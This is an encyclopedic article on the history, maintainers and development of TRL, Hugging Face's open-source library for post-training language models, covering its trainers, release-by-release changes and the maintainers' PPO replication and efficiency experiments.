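# TRL at Hugging Face: its maintainers and development history

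## What TRL is and who built it: the record of authorship

TRL is an open-source Python library for post-training language models, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into one that people can use. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and publishes the Transformers library for running them, maintains TRL and distributes it under the Apache 2.0 licence. Leandro von Werra, a data scientist in Bern, began it in March 2020 as an implementation of a single training method. Version 1.0 came out on 31 March 2026, and by then the library covered more than 75 methods, according to Hugging Face's release announcement, *TRL v1.0* (2026). The initials originally stood for Transformer Reinforcement Learning. The transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current language models, and the first version offered only reinforcement learning.

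According to the same post, hundreds of people contributed over those six years. The evidence of who did what comes from the author list that the project asks researchers to cite, the notes for each release, and counts of the changes each person submitted. Most outsiders see the author list, but it is the least informative of these sources for the years since 2024.

### Post-training and its methods

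A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Nathan Lambert (2026), one of TRL's listed authors, defines post-training as the techniques that make such a model more useful for particular tasks. He traces the term to OpenAI, which first used it prominently in public with GPT-4 in 2023. TRL, which the term now describes, began three years earlier.

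In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simplest of the methods, the developer collects prompts with good responses, and the model learns to imitate them. A reward model is a second model that learns from people's comparisons between responses to score new ones. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method that uses these scores as rewards for the first model's responses. It updates the model to make well-rewarded responses more likely, while limiting the size of each update. PPO usually also trains another network, the critic, to predict the reward. OpenAI used SFT, reward modelling and PPO, in that order, to train InstructGPT in 2022, and Lambert treats this as the canonical early recipe.

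Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from 2023, removed the need for a separate reward model and for sampling new responses during training. It learns directly from pairs of better and worse responses. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only single responses marked good or bad.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) go back to sampling but drop the critic. Both sample several responses to the same prompt and compare each response's reward with the group's. Suppose a model attempts a maths problem four times and succeeds once, with a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. RLOO compares each reward with the average of the other three, so the correct answer is 1 above its baseline and each wrong one is a third below. GRPO compares each reward with the average of all four, which is 0.25, and in its original form divides the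 difference by the spread of rewards in the group. On tasks like this, checking the answer can replace a learned reward model. The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, its reasoning model of January 2025.

TRL packages each method as a trainer, a Python class that takes a model and a dataset and runs the training. According to Hugging Face's *TRL*, the project's own description as of August 2026, every trainer is a light wrapper around the general-purpose trainer in Transformers. The general trainer handles what all methods share, such as spreading the work over several machines, and the TRL class adds what each method needs. For example, DPOTrainer expects a dataset of preference pairs, while GRPOTrainer takes prompts and a function that computes the reward.

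### The library of 2020 and its first example

Version 0.0.2 offered PPO for one model, OpenAI's GPT-2, according to *Welcome to Transformer Reinforcement Learning (trl)* on PyPI, the index from which Python users install packages. The structure of the PPO code largely followed "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences", a 2019 paper in which Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2 on human judgments. The whole library, including examples, consisted of seven Jupyter notebooks, which are documents that mix code with text. The source package grew from 17.9 kilobytes in that version to 818.4 kilobytes in version 1.11.0, in August 2026.

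The main example taught GPT-2 to write favourable film reviews. *Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, a log of one run on the site of the experiment-tracking company Weights & Biases, describes the process. GPT-2 received the first few words of a review from the IMDB film site and wrote the rest. A second model, a version of Google's BERT trained to predict sentiment on the same collection of reviews, scored how positive the result was. PPO then adjusted GPT-2 to make high-scoring text more likely. Each round covered 256 reviews, and the full run took about two hours on a single P6000 workstation graphics card.

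The classifier's score was only part of the objective. A model that chases a score alone can drift into text that the classifier rates highly and no person would write, so the training also compared GPT-2 at every step with a copy of itself from before training. The gap between the two models' predictions, a quantity called the KL divergence, came off the reward:

return = reward − β × KL

The coefficient β rose or fell during the run to keep the divergence near a preset target.

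In the first ten steps the reviews were mostly mediocre, with widely scattered scores; later a solid band of high scores appeared. That is good evidence that the training loop worked, but weaker evidence that the writing improved, because the same classifier provided the rewards and measured progress, and the experiment involved no human preferences. At one point PPO exploited quirks in how Transformers generated text, and von Werra used plots of token probabilities to help investigate.

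Examples derived from this one stayed in the project for more than five years. A contributor deleted the sentiment-tuning examples in version 0.25.0, in late 2025, according to Hugging Face's *Releases*.

### From a personal repository to a company one

Von Werra created TRL before he joined Hugging Face. TRL's GitHub repository dates from 27 March 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. He was between two data science jobs at the time, according to the employment history in Stackforce's *Leandro von Werra*. He had left Spoud.io, a firm in the Bern area, in November 2019, and he joined the insurer Die Mobiliar in May 2020. He also lectured at the Bern University of Applied Sciences throughout this period. The same source gives August 2021 as the date he joined Hugging Face as a machine learning engineer, and June 2024 as the date he became its head of research.

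Stackforce is a recruitment site that aggregates profiles, and no first-hand source for the August 2021 date has turned up. There is better evidence that TRL had users before Leandro von Werra joined Hugging Face. An older author biography, Porchlight Books' *Leandro Von Werra*, places him at Swiss Mobiliar and already describes him as the creator of a popular library that combines Transformers with reinforcement learning.

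Hugging Face took the project on gradually. By January 2023 it was building TRL's documentation from lvwerra/trl, the repository under von Werra's personal account. The version 0.1.1 pages of Hugging Face's *TRL* still covered only PPO, though for BLOOM and GPT-Neo as well as GPT-2. The repository moved to huggingface/trl on 8 or 9 August 2023. The documentation built on the 8th links to the old address, and the next day's build links to the new one. If the Stackforce date is right, TRL had by then been a Hugging Face employee's personal repository for two years.

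### The citation list

The TRL project provides a citation entry for researchers who use the library. PyPI's *TRL* shows that at version 0.5.0, in the summer of 2023, the entry named von Werra, Younes Belkada, Lewis Tunstall, Edward Beeching, Tristan Thrush and Nathan Lambert. The later list adds Shengyi Huang, Kashif Rasul and Quentin Gallouédec, in that order. The entry doesn't date these additions, but all nine names were there by August 2025.

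The list of cited authors lagged behind the work from early on. PyUp, a service that tracks Python packages, has a copy of the 0.5.0 release notes. They credit Rasul with the DPO trainer, the main addition in that version, and Huang with reworking gradient accumulation, a technique for imitating large training batches on small machines. Neither man was yet a cited author. Thrush, Lambert and von Werra were already cited, but they have no credits in those notes.

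Another measure is the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a maintainer reviews and may merge. Ecosyste.ms' *trl* ranks the fifteen people who had submitted the most by about August 2025. Gallouédec had 351, Rasul 85, Belkada 67, Tunstall 54, Huang 27 and Beeching 24. Von Werra, Thrush and Lambert are not among the fifteen.

Von Werra founded TRL, but it is unclear when he stopped working on it regularly. He remains at Hugging Face. PyCon DE's *Leandro von Werra*, a 2025 conference page, lists him as head of research, and his Hugging Face profile, *Leandro von Werra*, still showed the affiliation in June 2026.

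Belkada did much of the maintenance in 2023. Nine of the 28 changes in the 0.5.0 release notes are his, including a large reorganisation of the examples and documentation and fixes to the SFT and PPO trainers. He was still contributing in early 2024, when he added a feature to version 0.7.8 for users of Unsloth, a library that speeds up TRL, according to the release notes reproduced in Safety's *Trl*. His departure date and current job are unconfirmed.

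Tunstall and Beeching are both credited with changes at each end of the period. In 2023 Tunstall corrected how the library picks a processor on machines with several, and in late 2025 he connected it to OpenEnv, Meta's framework for the simulated environments in which AI agents practise tasks. SourcePulse's *Leandro von Werra*, which copies biographies from GitHub, listed Tunstall as a research engineer at Hugging Face in August 2025, and his Hugging Face profile still listed the company in June 2026. Beeching's change in version 0.5.0 computed the KL penalty over all the tokens the model could have generated, while the existing method used only those it did generate. Two years later he added an option that frees graphics memory by putting the text-generation engine to sleep while the model updates. No page of Beeching's own confirms his current job.

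Lambert's part is less clear. According to *SDS 791*, a Super Data Science podcast interview, he helped build a Hugging Face research team for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the family of methods that includes reward models and PPO, and then became a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. His own list of projects suggests that he moved in autumn 2023, since it dates Zephyr β, a Hugging Face model with Tunstall as lead author, to October and Tülu 2, an Allen Institute model, to November. By 20 November 2026 he was executive director of Trillium Labs. Thrush appears only as a name on the author list, with no specific work, dates or confirmed post. Either man may have contributed ideas, experiments or reviews, which release notes don't record.

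Huang was active from 2023 into 2024 and is best known in the project for replicating published PPO results. Notes from 2024, which Safety also reproduces, show him setting the version number for the next round of development. This is a routine step after a release and suggests that he was handling releases at the time. Rasul's work runs from the DPO trainer in 2023 to late 2025, when he wrote GOLD, an experimental trainer for distillation (training one model to match the outputs of another). Neither man has a page of his own that confirms his current position, and Huang's departure date is also unconfirmed.

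### Who has led the work since 2024

Gallouédec's name first appears in the same 2024 release notes as Huang's version change, beside an upgrade to the project's automated checks. A year later he had submitted more than four times as many pull requests as anyone else, about 26 per cent of the 1,331 that Ecosyste.ms had counted. That count is incomplete, because the index held only 2,538 issues and pull requests when GitHub's shared numbering for the two had reached almost 4,000. It also gives a corrected typo the same weight as a new trainer. Even so, missing records are unlikely to explain so large a gap, and the release notes also suggest that he was a major contributor. Eight of the 15 new features in version 0.24.0 are his, and in 0.26.0 he extended GRPOTrainer so that models can learn to use external tools. He announced version 1.4 on Hugging Face in 2026. His Hugging Face profile, *Quentin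 Gallouédec*, lists him in both the company's organisation and TRL's as of November 2026, but gives no job title.

Two people not on the citation list did much of the remaining work in late 2025. Albert Villanova del Moral made six of the 11 fixes in version 0.25.0 and the only change in 0.26.2. He also wrote many of the warnings to users that a class has moved. He was not among the fifteen leading submitters in August 2025, so most of this work must have come later. His Hugging Face profile describes him as a machine learning engineer there, and in 2026 he published an article on how TRL synchronises the weights of very large models. Sergio Paniego worked mainly on teaching material, and half of the 26 documentation entries in 0.25.0 are his. He also contributed code, including a change that saves graphics memory when training compressed models.

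Of the nine cited authors, only Gallouédec, Rasul, Tunstall and Beeching have credits for new features in versions 0.23 to 0.26, released in late 2025. *TRL v1.0*, the March 2026 announcement of version 1.0, shows the same turnover. Gallouédec, Steven Liu, Pedro Cuenca and Paniego wrote it on behalf of the project, and none of the six authors from 2023 signed it. A byline is weaker evidence of who develops TRL than a release note, since it identifies the writers of a post, and Liu and Cuenca have no credits for features in those late-2025 releases.

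The citation entry still listed the same nine authors in August 2026. Between August 2025 and January 2026, someone changed the expansion of the initials from "Transformer" to "Transformers" Reinforcement Learning and made the entry a software citation, but left the authors unchanged. Other parts of the citation file were also out of date. In August 2025, its abstract still presented TRL as a library for PPO. The author list is a fair guide to the founder and to the people around the project up to about 2024. Gallouédec comes last because new names go at the end, and the list omits Villanova del Moral and Paniego, as well as the contributors outside Hugging Face who wrote several of the newer GRPO variants.

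## What the release notes show: methods added, rewritten and retired

TRL's release notes list the changes in each version, usually with the contributor's name. They are good evidence of what the maintainers added and removed, and when. They seldom include the reason for a change, and they don't include estimates of how many users it affected.

This table's dates up to version 1.0.0 come from von Werra's *trl 1.0.0* (2026), the library's entry in a copy of the Python package index. The index dates version 1.0.0 to 30 March 2026, a day before Hugging Face announced it.

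| Version | Date | Main change | Research it followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0.1 | 30 March 2020 | First release, with PPO only | OpenAI's 2019 work on human preferences |
| 0.5.0 | 2 August 2023 | DPO trainer | DPO paper, May 2023 |
| 0.8.2 | 11 April 2024 | ORPO and CPO trainers | ORPO from KAIST, a South Korean university; the CPO method |
| 0.9.3 | 5 June 2024 | RLOO trainer and a second PPO trainer | Cohere's RLOO paper, February 2024; a PPO replication, March 2024 |
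| 0.11.0 | 19 September 2024 | XPO, Nash-MD and GKD trainers; original PPO trainer deprecated | Work at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, MIT and Wisconsin |
| 0.12.0 | 1 November 2024 | Second PPO trainer replaces the original | None |
| 0.14.0 (probably) | 29 January 2025 | GRPO trainer | DeepSeek paper, February 2024 |
| 0.24.0 | 16 October 2025 | Experimental area created; three trainers removed | None |
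| 0.26.0 | 9 December 2025 | Tool use in GRPO; nine trainers moved to the experimental area | None for the move |
| 1.0.0 | 30 March 2026 | Five trainers in the stable core | None |
| 1.11.0 | By August 2026 | KTO and distillation trainers in the stable core by this version | None for the promotions |
| 1.14 | By 10 September 2026 | Asynchronous GRPO can train small adapters | None |

### From PPO to a catalogue of methods

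Von Werra published four versions between March 2020 and May 2022, all built around PPO, and the fourth came more than fourteen months after the third. Version 0.2.0 came out on 25 January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and another 21 releases followed that year. The 0.5.0 notes include fixes to the trainers for SFT and reward models, so the library had added both by that summer.

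DPO arrived in version 0.5.0, according to PyUp's copy of Hugging Face's release notes, a little over two months after the DPO paper appeared in late May 2023. Work on the code started well before the release. GitHub numbers pull requests in the order people open them, and Rasul's DPO trainer has the lowest number of any change in those notes. Users who installed TRL directly from its repository could use a new trainer as soon as a maintainer merged it, so their wait was shorter than the gap between paper and release.

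Over the next year the library added many variations on DPO. Training with DPO normally needs two copies of the model in memory, one that learns and one that stays fixed for comparison. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) and Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) both drop the fixed copy, and version 0.8.2 added trainers for both. Hugging Face's *ORPO Trainer & Vision LLMs support for SFTTrainer, KTO fixes* shows that the same release extended SFT to models that take images as well as text.

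Some new methods were added as options in existing trainers. Hugging Face's notes for version 0.9.3 list five additions to DPOTrainer, among them Robust DPO and Self-Play Preference Optimization. Most of them change only the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, and a user selects one with a setting. This partly explains how TRL could later be advertised as offering more than 75 methods with fewer than twenty main trainers. It also makes the number of trainers a poor measure of how much research TRL has incorporated.

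Version 0.11.0, released in September 2024, focused on online methods, in which the model generates new responses during training and a separate judge evaluates them. Ordinary DPO instead trains on fixed pairs of responses, which may differ greatly from what the model currently writes. The library already had Online DPO. Hugging Face added Nash-MD, from Google DeepMind, and Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), which is closely related to Online DPO but has a different theoretical account of how to learn from few samples.

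Nash-MD replaces the reward model's single score with a model that compares two responses directly. This pairwise model can represent circular preferences, where people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Training then aims for a model whose responses beat those of competing models, an approximation to a Nash equilibrium in game theory.

The same release added Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), also from Google DeepMind. In standard distillation, a small student model trains on existing text. In GKD, the student trains on responses it generates itself, with feedback from the larger teacher model, so training targets the mistakes the student actually makes.

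TRL added some of these methods sooner than others. RLOO arrived in version 0.9.3, a little over three months after Cohere's paper. GKD was added about fifteen months after its paper came out in June 2023.

### GRPO and tool use

GRPO had one of the longest lags between a method's paper and its addition to TRL, at about a year, compared with two months for DPO. The project description stored by Ecosyste.ms links the GRPO trainer to a DeepSeek paper from February 2024. The trainer probably first appeared in version 0.14.0, released on 29 January 2025. It was in the library by version 0.15.0, released on 13 February, since Safety's copy of the next release's notes lists fixes to it.

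TRL added GRPO in version 0.14.0 on 29 January 2025, within weeks of DeepSeek's release of R1. Hugging Face had announced Open-R1, its attempt to reproduce R1 in the open, the day before. The release notes don't give a reason for adding GRPO, but the timing suggests that a prominent model trained with it drew the maintainers' interest. DPO didn't need a prominent model to attract interest, because it was simpler than PPO and people could try it on preference data they already had.

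Much of the work on TRL then went into GRPO. In version 0.16.0, released in March 2025, Gallouédec let the trainer take several optimisation steps on each batch of sampled responses, a change he described as making it six times faster. Sampling is slow, so reusing each batch saves a lot of time. Another contributor stopped the trainer from loading the fixed comparison copy of the model when β, the weight on the KL penalty, is zero, because the copy then takes up memory without being used. Beeching corrected how the loss was normalised.

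A subtler problem came from the software that generates the responses. TRL can use vLLM, an open-source engine for fast text generation, while separate code updates the model. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical. The model therefore learns from samples that don't quite match its own predictions. Version 0.23.0 added a correction called truncated importance sampling, which multiplies a token's contribution to the update by

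min(p_train / p_generate, C)

Here p_train is the token's probability in the training code and p_generate is its probability in vLLM. A token gets more weight if its probability is higher in the training code than in vLLM, but the cap C, which is 2 in Hugging Face's example, prevents a few extreme ratios from dominating the update.

Gallouédec added tool use in version 0.26.0. The developer passes in ordinary Python functions, and the model can call them while it writes a response. In the example from the notes, the tool multiplies two whole numbers and the dataset contains six multiplication questions. The reward is 1 if the correct number appears anywhere in the model's last message and 0 otherwise. This reward is crude because it doesn't check whether the model used the tool, and a message that lists several guesses, one of them correct, would score as well as one with only the correct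 answer.

The release also added two losses, CISPO and SAPO, for GRPO. CISPO came from the Chinese company MiniMax, and SAPO replaces GRPO's abrupt limit on large updates with a gradual one. Users can try either by changing one line, the `loss_type` setting. DPOTrainer had gained losses in the same way the year before.

### PPO's second version and its demotion

PPO's changes were the most disruptive. In June 2024 Huang contributed a second PPO trainer, PPOv2Trainer, alongside the RLOO trainer. Hugging Face described PPOv2Trainer as experimental and, based on a replication published that March, closer to OpenAI's implementation. The original PPOTrainer remained, so existing code did not need to change yet. Belkada was still adding to the original and fixing it in the same release, so for a while the project maintained two PPO trainers.

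Version 0.11.0 deprecated the original trainer on 19 September. Hugging Face wanted a consistent interface across its trainers, according to the release notes, which rarely include a reason for a change. Code written for the original still ran, but its owners had to update it before version 0.12.0, which came out six weeks later.

Version 0.12.0 removed the original PPOTrainer and gave its name to PPOv2Trainer. Hugging Face told people who had already switched to PPOv2Trainer to delete "v2" from the class name, though the old name kept working for one more release. They also had to rename the `tokenizer` argument to `processing_class`, a change made throughout the library. Only the SFT and DPO trainers still accepted `tokenizer`.

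People who hadn't switched to the replacement trainer faced much more work. With the original, users wrote their own training loop, which generated responses, scored them, and passed the prompts, responses and scores to a method called `step`. The replacement takes a reward model, a critic and a dataset, and runs the whole loop when the user calls `train`. A script from 2023 could still import `PPOTrainer`, but it would get a class that worked differently. Reusing the name made the library tidier, but it also made users less likely to notice the change before their scripts failed.

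The new PPOTrainer stayed in the main module for thirteen months. In version 0.26.0, released in December 2025, a contributor moved it to `trl.experimental.ppo`, so users had to update their imports. Villanova del Moral's warnings gave them some time to do this. More importantly, PPO code could now change or be removed in any release.

By then GRPO and RLOO had made the critic look unnecessary. In June 2026, however, the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly restored a critic in the training of its model GLM-5.2, though no first-hand account from Z.ai has turned up. A developer might do so because GRPO, in its basic form, gives every token in a response the same credit, based on the reward for the whole response. A critic estimates the likely reward at each point, so it can separate a useful early step from a later mistake. This could matter a great deal for an agent that takes hundreds of steps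 before it receives any reward.

The report about GLM-5.2 is a reason to doubt that PPO's demotion shows critics are obsolete. It is a much weaker reason to think the maintainers made a mistake. Hugging Face decides which trainers to promote by weighing their use against the work of maintaining them, and one large developer's choice reveals little about how many TRL users want PPO. The demotion was also reversible, since PPOTrainer was still available in August 2026 and the maintainers could promote it if demand returned. Until then, its users have working code but no promise that it will stay the same.

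### The clean-up of late 2025

PPO's move was part of a wider reorganisation that took less than two months. It began with version 0.24.0 in October, when the contributor August-murr created the experimental area. The area first held variants of GRPO and related techniques, including one that replaces groups of responses that all earned the same reward. The model learns nothing from such groups, because every reward equals the group's average.

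In the same version, Gallouédec removed three trainers that the project had already deprecated. AlignPropTrainer and DDPOTrainer were for image generators such as Stable Diffusion, and had never fitted easily into a library for language models. Hugging Face had published a guide to DDPO about two years earlier, in September 2023. The third, IterativeSFTTrainer, let developers generate or filter data between training steps. Hugging Face introduced it in late 2023 as a main feature of the release titled *IterativeTrainer, NEFTune and major bugfixes for DPOTrainer and Distributed Training*.

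Ten more trainers moved out of the main module but stayed in the library. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), which uses the same kind of data as KTO, moved in version 0.25.0. PPO, KTO, ORPO, CPO, XPO, Nash-MD, Online DPO, GKD and a trainer for reward models that score each step of an answer followed in version 0.26.0. One contributor, behroozazarkhalili, carried out eight of these nine moves. The notes for that release list each move in a single line, without explanation.

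Before the clean-up, the main module held 18 trainers. Gallouédec removed three, ten moved to the experimental area, and five stayed. Those five, for SFT, DPO, reward modelling, RLOO and GRPO, became the stable core of version 1.0. The maintainers' priorities had shifted quickly. All three trainers introduced as new methods in version 0.11.0 were in the experimental area fifteen months later, along with both new trainers from 0.8.2.

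New methods also began to go straight into the experimental area, including Rasul's GOLD trainer and a preference-based trainer called PAPO in version 0.25.0, and a distillation method called MiniLLM in 0.26.0. The maintainers could now add a method without committing to support it for years, a commitment they had in effect made with ORPO and CPO.

In June 2026 Hugging Face's documentation listed five stable trainers and eleven experimental ones, which were the ten that had moved plus MiniLLM. The list omitted GOLD and PAPO, so it understates how large the experimental area became.

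### Releases and promotions after 1.0

The releases after version 1.0 followed the same pattern. Version 1.2 added an experimental trainer for Simple Self-Distillation, a method from Apple. As Gallouédec described it, the model answers a set of prompts and then trains on its own unchecked answers, without a teacher, reward model or reinforcement learning. Version 1.3 added an experimental trainer for Triple Preference Optimization and supported Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 models on the day they came out. Much of the work in these releases concerned particular model families, because each has its own format for conversations and tool calls, and a trainer that gets the format wrong will teach the model the wrong thing.

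KTO was the first of the ten demoted trainers to return. Hugging Face first offered it in late 2023 as one of the losses in DPOTrainer. By April 2024 it had its own trainer, which needed a round of fixes for data handling, reporting and hanging runs. After the trainer moved to the experimental area, contributors rewrote parts of it to match DPOTrainer. Version 1.3 alone included twelve pull requests for this, and Gallouédec wrote that promotion was "now in reach". By August 2026 Hugging Face's documentation listed KTO as stable.

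The alignment work suggests that KTO had stayed out because its different structure made it harder to maintain. Trainers with the same structure are easier to maintain because a fix to one can often be applied to the other. A demoted method could therefore return because someone had made it easier to maintain, even if no more people were using it. Whether KTO's use also grew is unknown.

DistillationTrainer also joined the stable core by August. According to PyPI, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, on text that the student generates. GKDTrainer had offered something close to this since 2024 but remained experimental. As with PPO, a later implementation overtook an earlier one, although this time the two kept separate names. The stable core now had seven trainers, and the documentation listed ten experimental ones. DistillationTrainer had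 not been on the June list, so that list had omitted at least one trainer close to promotion.

TRL had reached version 1.14 by 10 September 2026. It had released fourteen minor versions in the less than six months since 1.0, compared with thirteen in all of 2025. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) describes version 1.14's main addition for AsyncGRPOTrainer, a version of GRPO that generates responses and updates the model at the same time. The trainer can now adjust only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, and send just those to the machines that generate text.

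## What the maintainers measured: replication, cost and agent training

TRL's maintainers published experiments as evidence that new trainers work, which release notes rarely include. The first were two studies of PPO, in 2023 and 2024. The maintainers compared their results with OpenAI's because faulty PPO code often still runs and raises the reward, so reading the code or watching the score is a poor check.

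### Reproducing OpenAI's PPO results

In Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), Huang, Tianlin Liu and von Werra used current tools to rewrite the OpenAI code behind the 2019 paper that von Werra had followed when he started TRL. They trained GPT-2 to continue text in a positive or a descriptive style. Part of OpenAI's data had disappeared or become corrupted, so they substituted similar text. Their learning curves, which plot measures such as reward during training, were nearly identical to those from OpenAI's code. Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024) presented the study under the same title at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

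One unexpected obstacle was Adam, the standard algorithm for turning gradients into changes to a model's weights. Adam divides each change by a running measure of the gradient's size plus a small constant, ε, which keeps the result from growing too large. OpenAI had used the TensorFlow framework, where the constant stays the same throughout training. In PyTorch, which TRL uses, it is in effect

ε × √(1 − β₂ᵗ)

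Here t is the number of updates so far and β₂ is a setting just below 1. With the usual β₂ of 0.999, PyTorch's constant is about 3 per cent of TensorFlow's at the first update, so early changes to the model are larger in PyTorch.

The authors tested PyTorch's Adam and OpenAI's TensorFlow version on the same prompts, responses and rewards. After two rounds of training, PyTorch's Adam had made one token 1.8 times as likely as before, while OpenAI's version had made no token more than 1.2 times as likely. PPO's limit on large updates also took effect 4.4 times as often with PyTorch's Adam. When the authors wrote TensorFlow's formula in PyTorch, the figures came close to OpenAI's. The difference hardly affected the smallest GPT-2 model, but it caused sharp jumps in KL divergence in the largest.

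The maintainers left OpenAI's summarisation tasks out of their replication. A single run with the original code took almost four days on a server that cost $31 an hour, about $3,000 in total, and the summaries were poor even though the reward rose.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced a study that OpenAI published in 2020, in which a model writes short summaries of Reddit posts. Huang and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and ran SFT, reward modelling and PPO with four random seeds at each size. OpenAI had tuned the learning rate separately for each stage, but Huang and colleagues used one value throughout, which makes the work easier to repeat.

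GPT-3.5 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, and chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries nearly 80 per cent of the time. Both larger sizes also beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. But they are at least twice as big, so this is stronger evidence that the code works and gives better results with larger models than that it trains models better than OpenAI's code did.

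Two runs at the smallest size earned higher rewards than the others, but GPT-3.5, used as a judge, chose their summaries less than 20 per cent of the time. The models had begun to write whole sentences without spaces between the words. The separate judge made it possible to detect a failure that the rewards did not show, and von Werra's film-review experiment of 2020 had no such check. GPT-3.5 may favour longer summaries, and PPO made summaries longer, but PPO still beat SFT among summaries of similar length.

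The paper lists more than 20 details of the code, several of which are easy to get wrong. For example, developers often pad short examples to a common length with the same token that marks the end of a text. Training code ignores padding, so it ignores the real end marker too, and the model never learns to end a summary and often keeps writing. Huang and colleagues gave padding its own token.

The reward model learned to score a summary only at the end token, so its score for an unfinished summary is meaningless. The code therefore gives every response without an end token a fixed score of −1, which encourages the model being trained to finish within the length limit.

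The researchers also turned off dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network during training. PPO compares a token's probability before and after an update, and dropout changes that probability even when the model's weights are the same.

They supported these three choices mainly with explanations, but they did run a controlled test of reward whitening, which rescales the rewards within a batch. Whitening made the summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5 chose them less often, but summaries of similar length did about equally well with or without it.

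According to Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), PPOv2Trainer grew out of this study. It later took over the name PPOTrainer. The example command in *PPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for TRL's PPO code, uses the study's learning rate with data for the 2019 descriptive-writing task.

### RLOO against PPO

The 2024 post mainly introduced the RLOO trainer, which Hugging Face built on the new PPO code. Its experiments used the same summarisation task and started from the SFT and reward models that Huang and colleagues had trained.

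PPO keeps four models in memory: the model being trained, a fixed copy of it for comparison, the reward model and the critic. RLOO drops the critic, which saves more than a quarter of the memory because the critic is also being trained and needs memory for gradients and Adam's running averages. Hugging Face measured that RLOO used roughly 50 to 70 per cent less memory than PPO, depending on model size. RLOO also ran twice as fast as PPO at 1 billion parameters and up to three times as fast at 6.9 billion.

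With two sampled responses per prompt, the larger RLOO model produced summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human ones 78.7 per cent of the time. Cohere's RLOO paper had reported 74.2 per cent with two samples and 77.9 per cent with four. The smaller model reached 40.1 per cent, compared with 21.3 per cent after SFT alone. Hugging Face concluded that RLOO was competitive with PPO and better than DPO. These results come from one task with responses of about 50 tokens, so they are weak evidence about long chains of reasoning, where a critic might help more.

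Hugging Face also found a numerical problem with bf16, a 16-bit number format that many developers use for training. It saves memory but keeps only two or three significant digits. In this format, the model's probability for a token during generation differed slightly from its probability for the same token during training. PPO checks each token separately and ignores it if the ratio of the two probabilities falls outside a set range, here 0.8 to 1.2. RLOO treats the whole response as one action and multiplies the ratios together, so small errors accumulate. PPO discarded about 3 per cent of the data in a batch, while RLOO discarded 20 to 40 per cent, though in theory it should have discarded none.

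The post's worked example exaggerates the problem. It shows a ratio of 12.2 for one response, but the calculation includes ten tokens from generation and only nine from training. Over the nine tokens that match, the ratio is close to 1. The mismatch was still real, and the figures for whole batches are better evidence of it. The maintainers addressed a similar mismatch in 2025 by adding truncated importance sampling for text generated with vLLM.

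### Memory and idle hardware

By 2026 much of the maintainers' published testing concerned cost. Version 1.4 reduced the memory that SFT needs to calculate its loss. At each position in a text, the model's last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The loss at that position is

log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z_correct

where zⱼ is the score of token j and z_correct is the score of the token that actually comes next. Ordinary code stores the scores for all positions before it calculates the loss. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. A batch of 16,384 positions therefore produces some 2.5 billion scores, which take up 10 gigabytes at four bytes each.

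A chunked loss avoids this because the loss at each position depends only on the scores at that position. The code calculates the scores for a small block of positions, adds the losses to a running total and discards the scores. It recalculates them block by block when it needs the gradients, which repeats some arithmetic in the last layer. With blocks of 256 positions, the scores never take up more than about 156 megabytes at a time, and the result is the same apart from rounding.

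When announcing version 1.4, Gallouédec reported that memory use for Qwen3-14B on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs fell from 58.9 to 38.9 gigabytes per GPU, about a third. The saving is smaller with short texts or a small vocabulary because the scores then take up less of the total memory.

GRPO also wasted time. Before version 0.18.0, vLLM always ran on its own GPUs. Hugging Face's *No GPU left behind* explains that these sat idle while the model updated, and the training GPUs sat idle while vLLM generated text. Version 0.18.0 let training and generation share GPUs, but they still had to take turns. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, a survey of 16 reinforcement learning libraries, identifies two remaining delays in TRL. Training can't begin until the last response in a batch is complete, so one long answer holds up the rest. Training and generation also stop while the trainer sends new weights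 to vLLM.

AsyncGRPOTrainer generates responses and trains the model at the same time. According to Hugging Face's *Asynchronous GRPO*, a background worker sends prompts to vLLM, scores the responses and puts the results in a queue. Meanwhile, the main process takes samples from the queue and updates the model. After a set number of updates, it sends the new weights to vLLM. The drawback is that some responses come from a slightly older version of the model, and the gap grows when weights are sent less often. Hugging Face's *Async Distillation* describes the same design for TRL's asynchronous distillation trainer.

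Sending all of a model's weights in bf16 means transferring 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters and about two terabytes for one with a trillion. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) describes a way to send less. About 99 per cent of the weights, and never less than 98 per cent, stay the same from one update to the next because most changes are too small for bf16 to represent. TRL can therefore upload a file of only the changed weights to online storage, and vLLM downloads it from there. Hugging Face reported that this reduced each transfer for Qwen3-0.6B from 1.2 gigabytes to between 20 and 35 megabytes.

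In the September 2026 test, the trainer went further and sent only a LoRA adapter, which represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin ones. At rank 1, the smallest setting, a 1,000 by 1,000 table needs only 2,000 new numbers instead of a million. The whole adapter is a few megabytes, according to Dirhoussi, so the machines could exchange it through shared storage without NCCL, Nvidia's software for fast transfers between GPUs. The trainer and several copies of vLLM ran as separate jobs on separate machines. A small program sent each request to the copy that had already processed the beginning of the same text.

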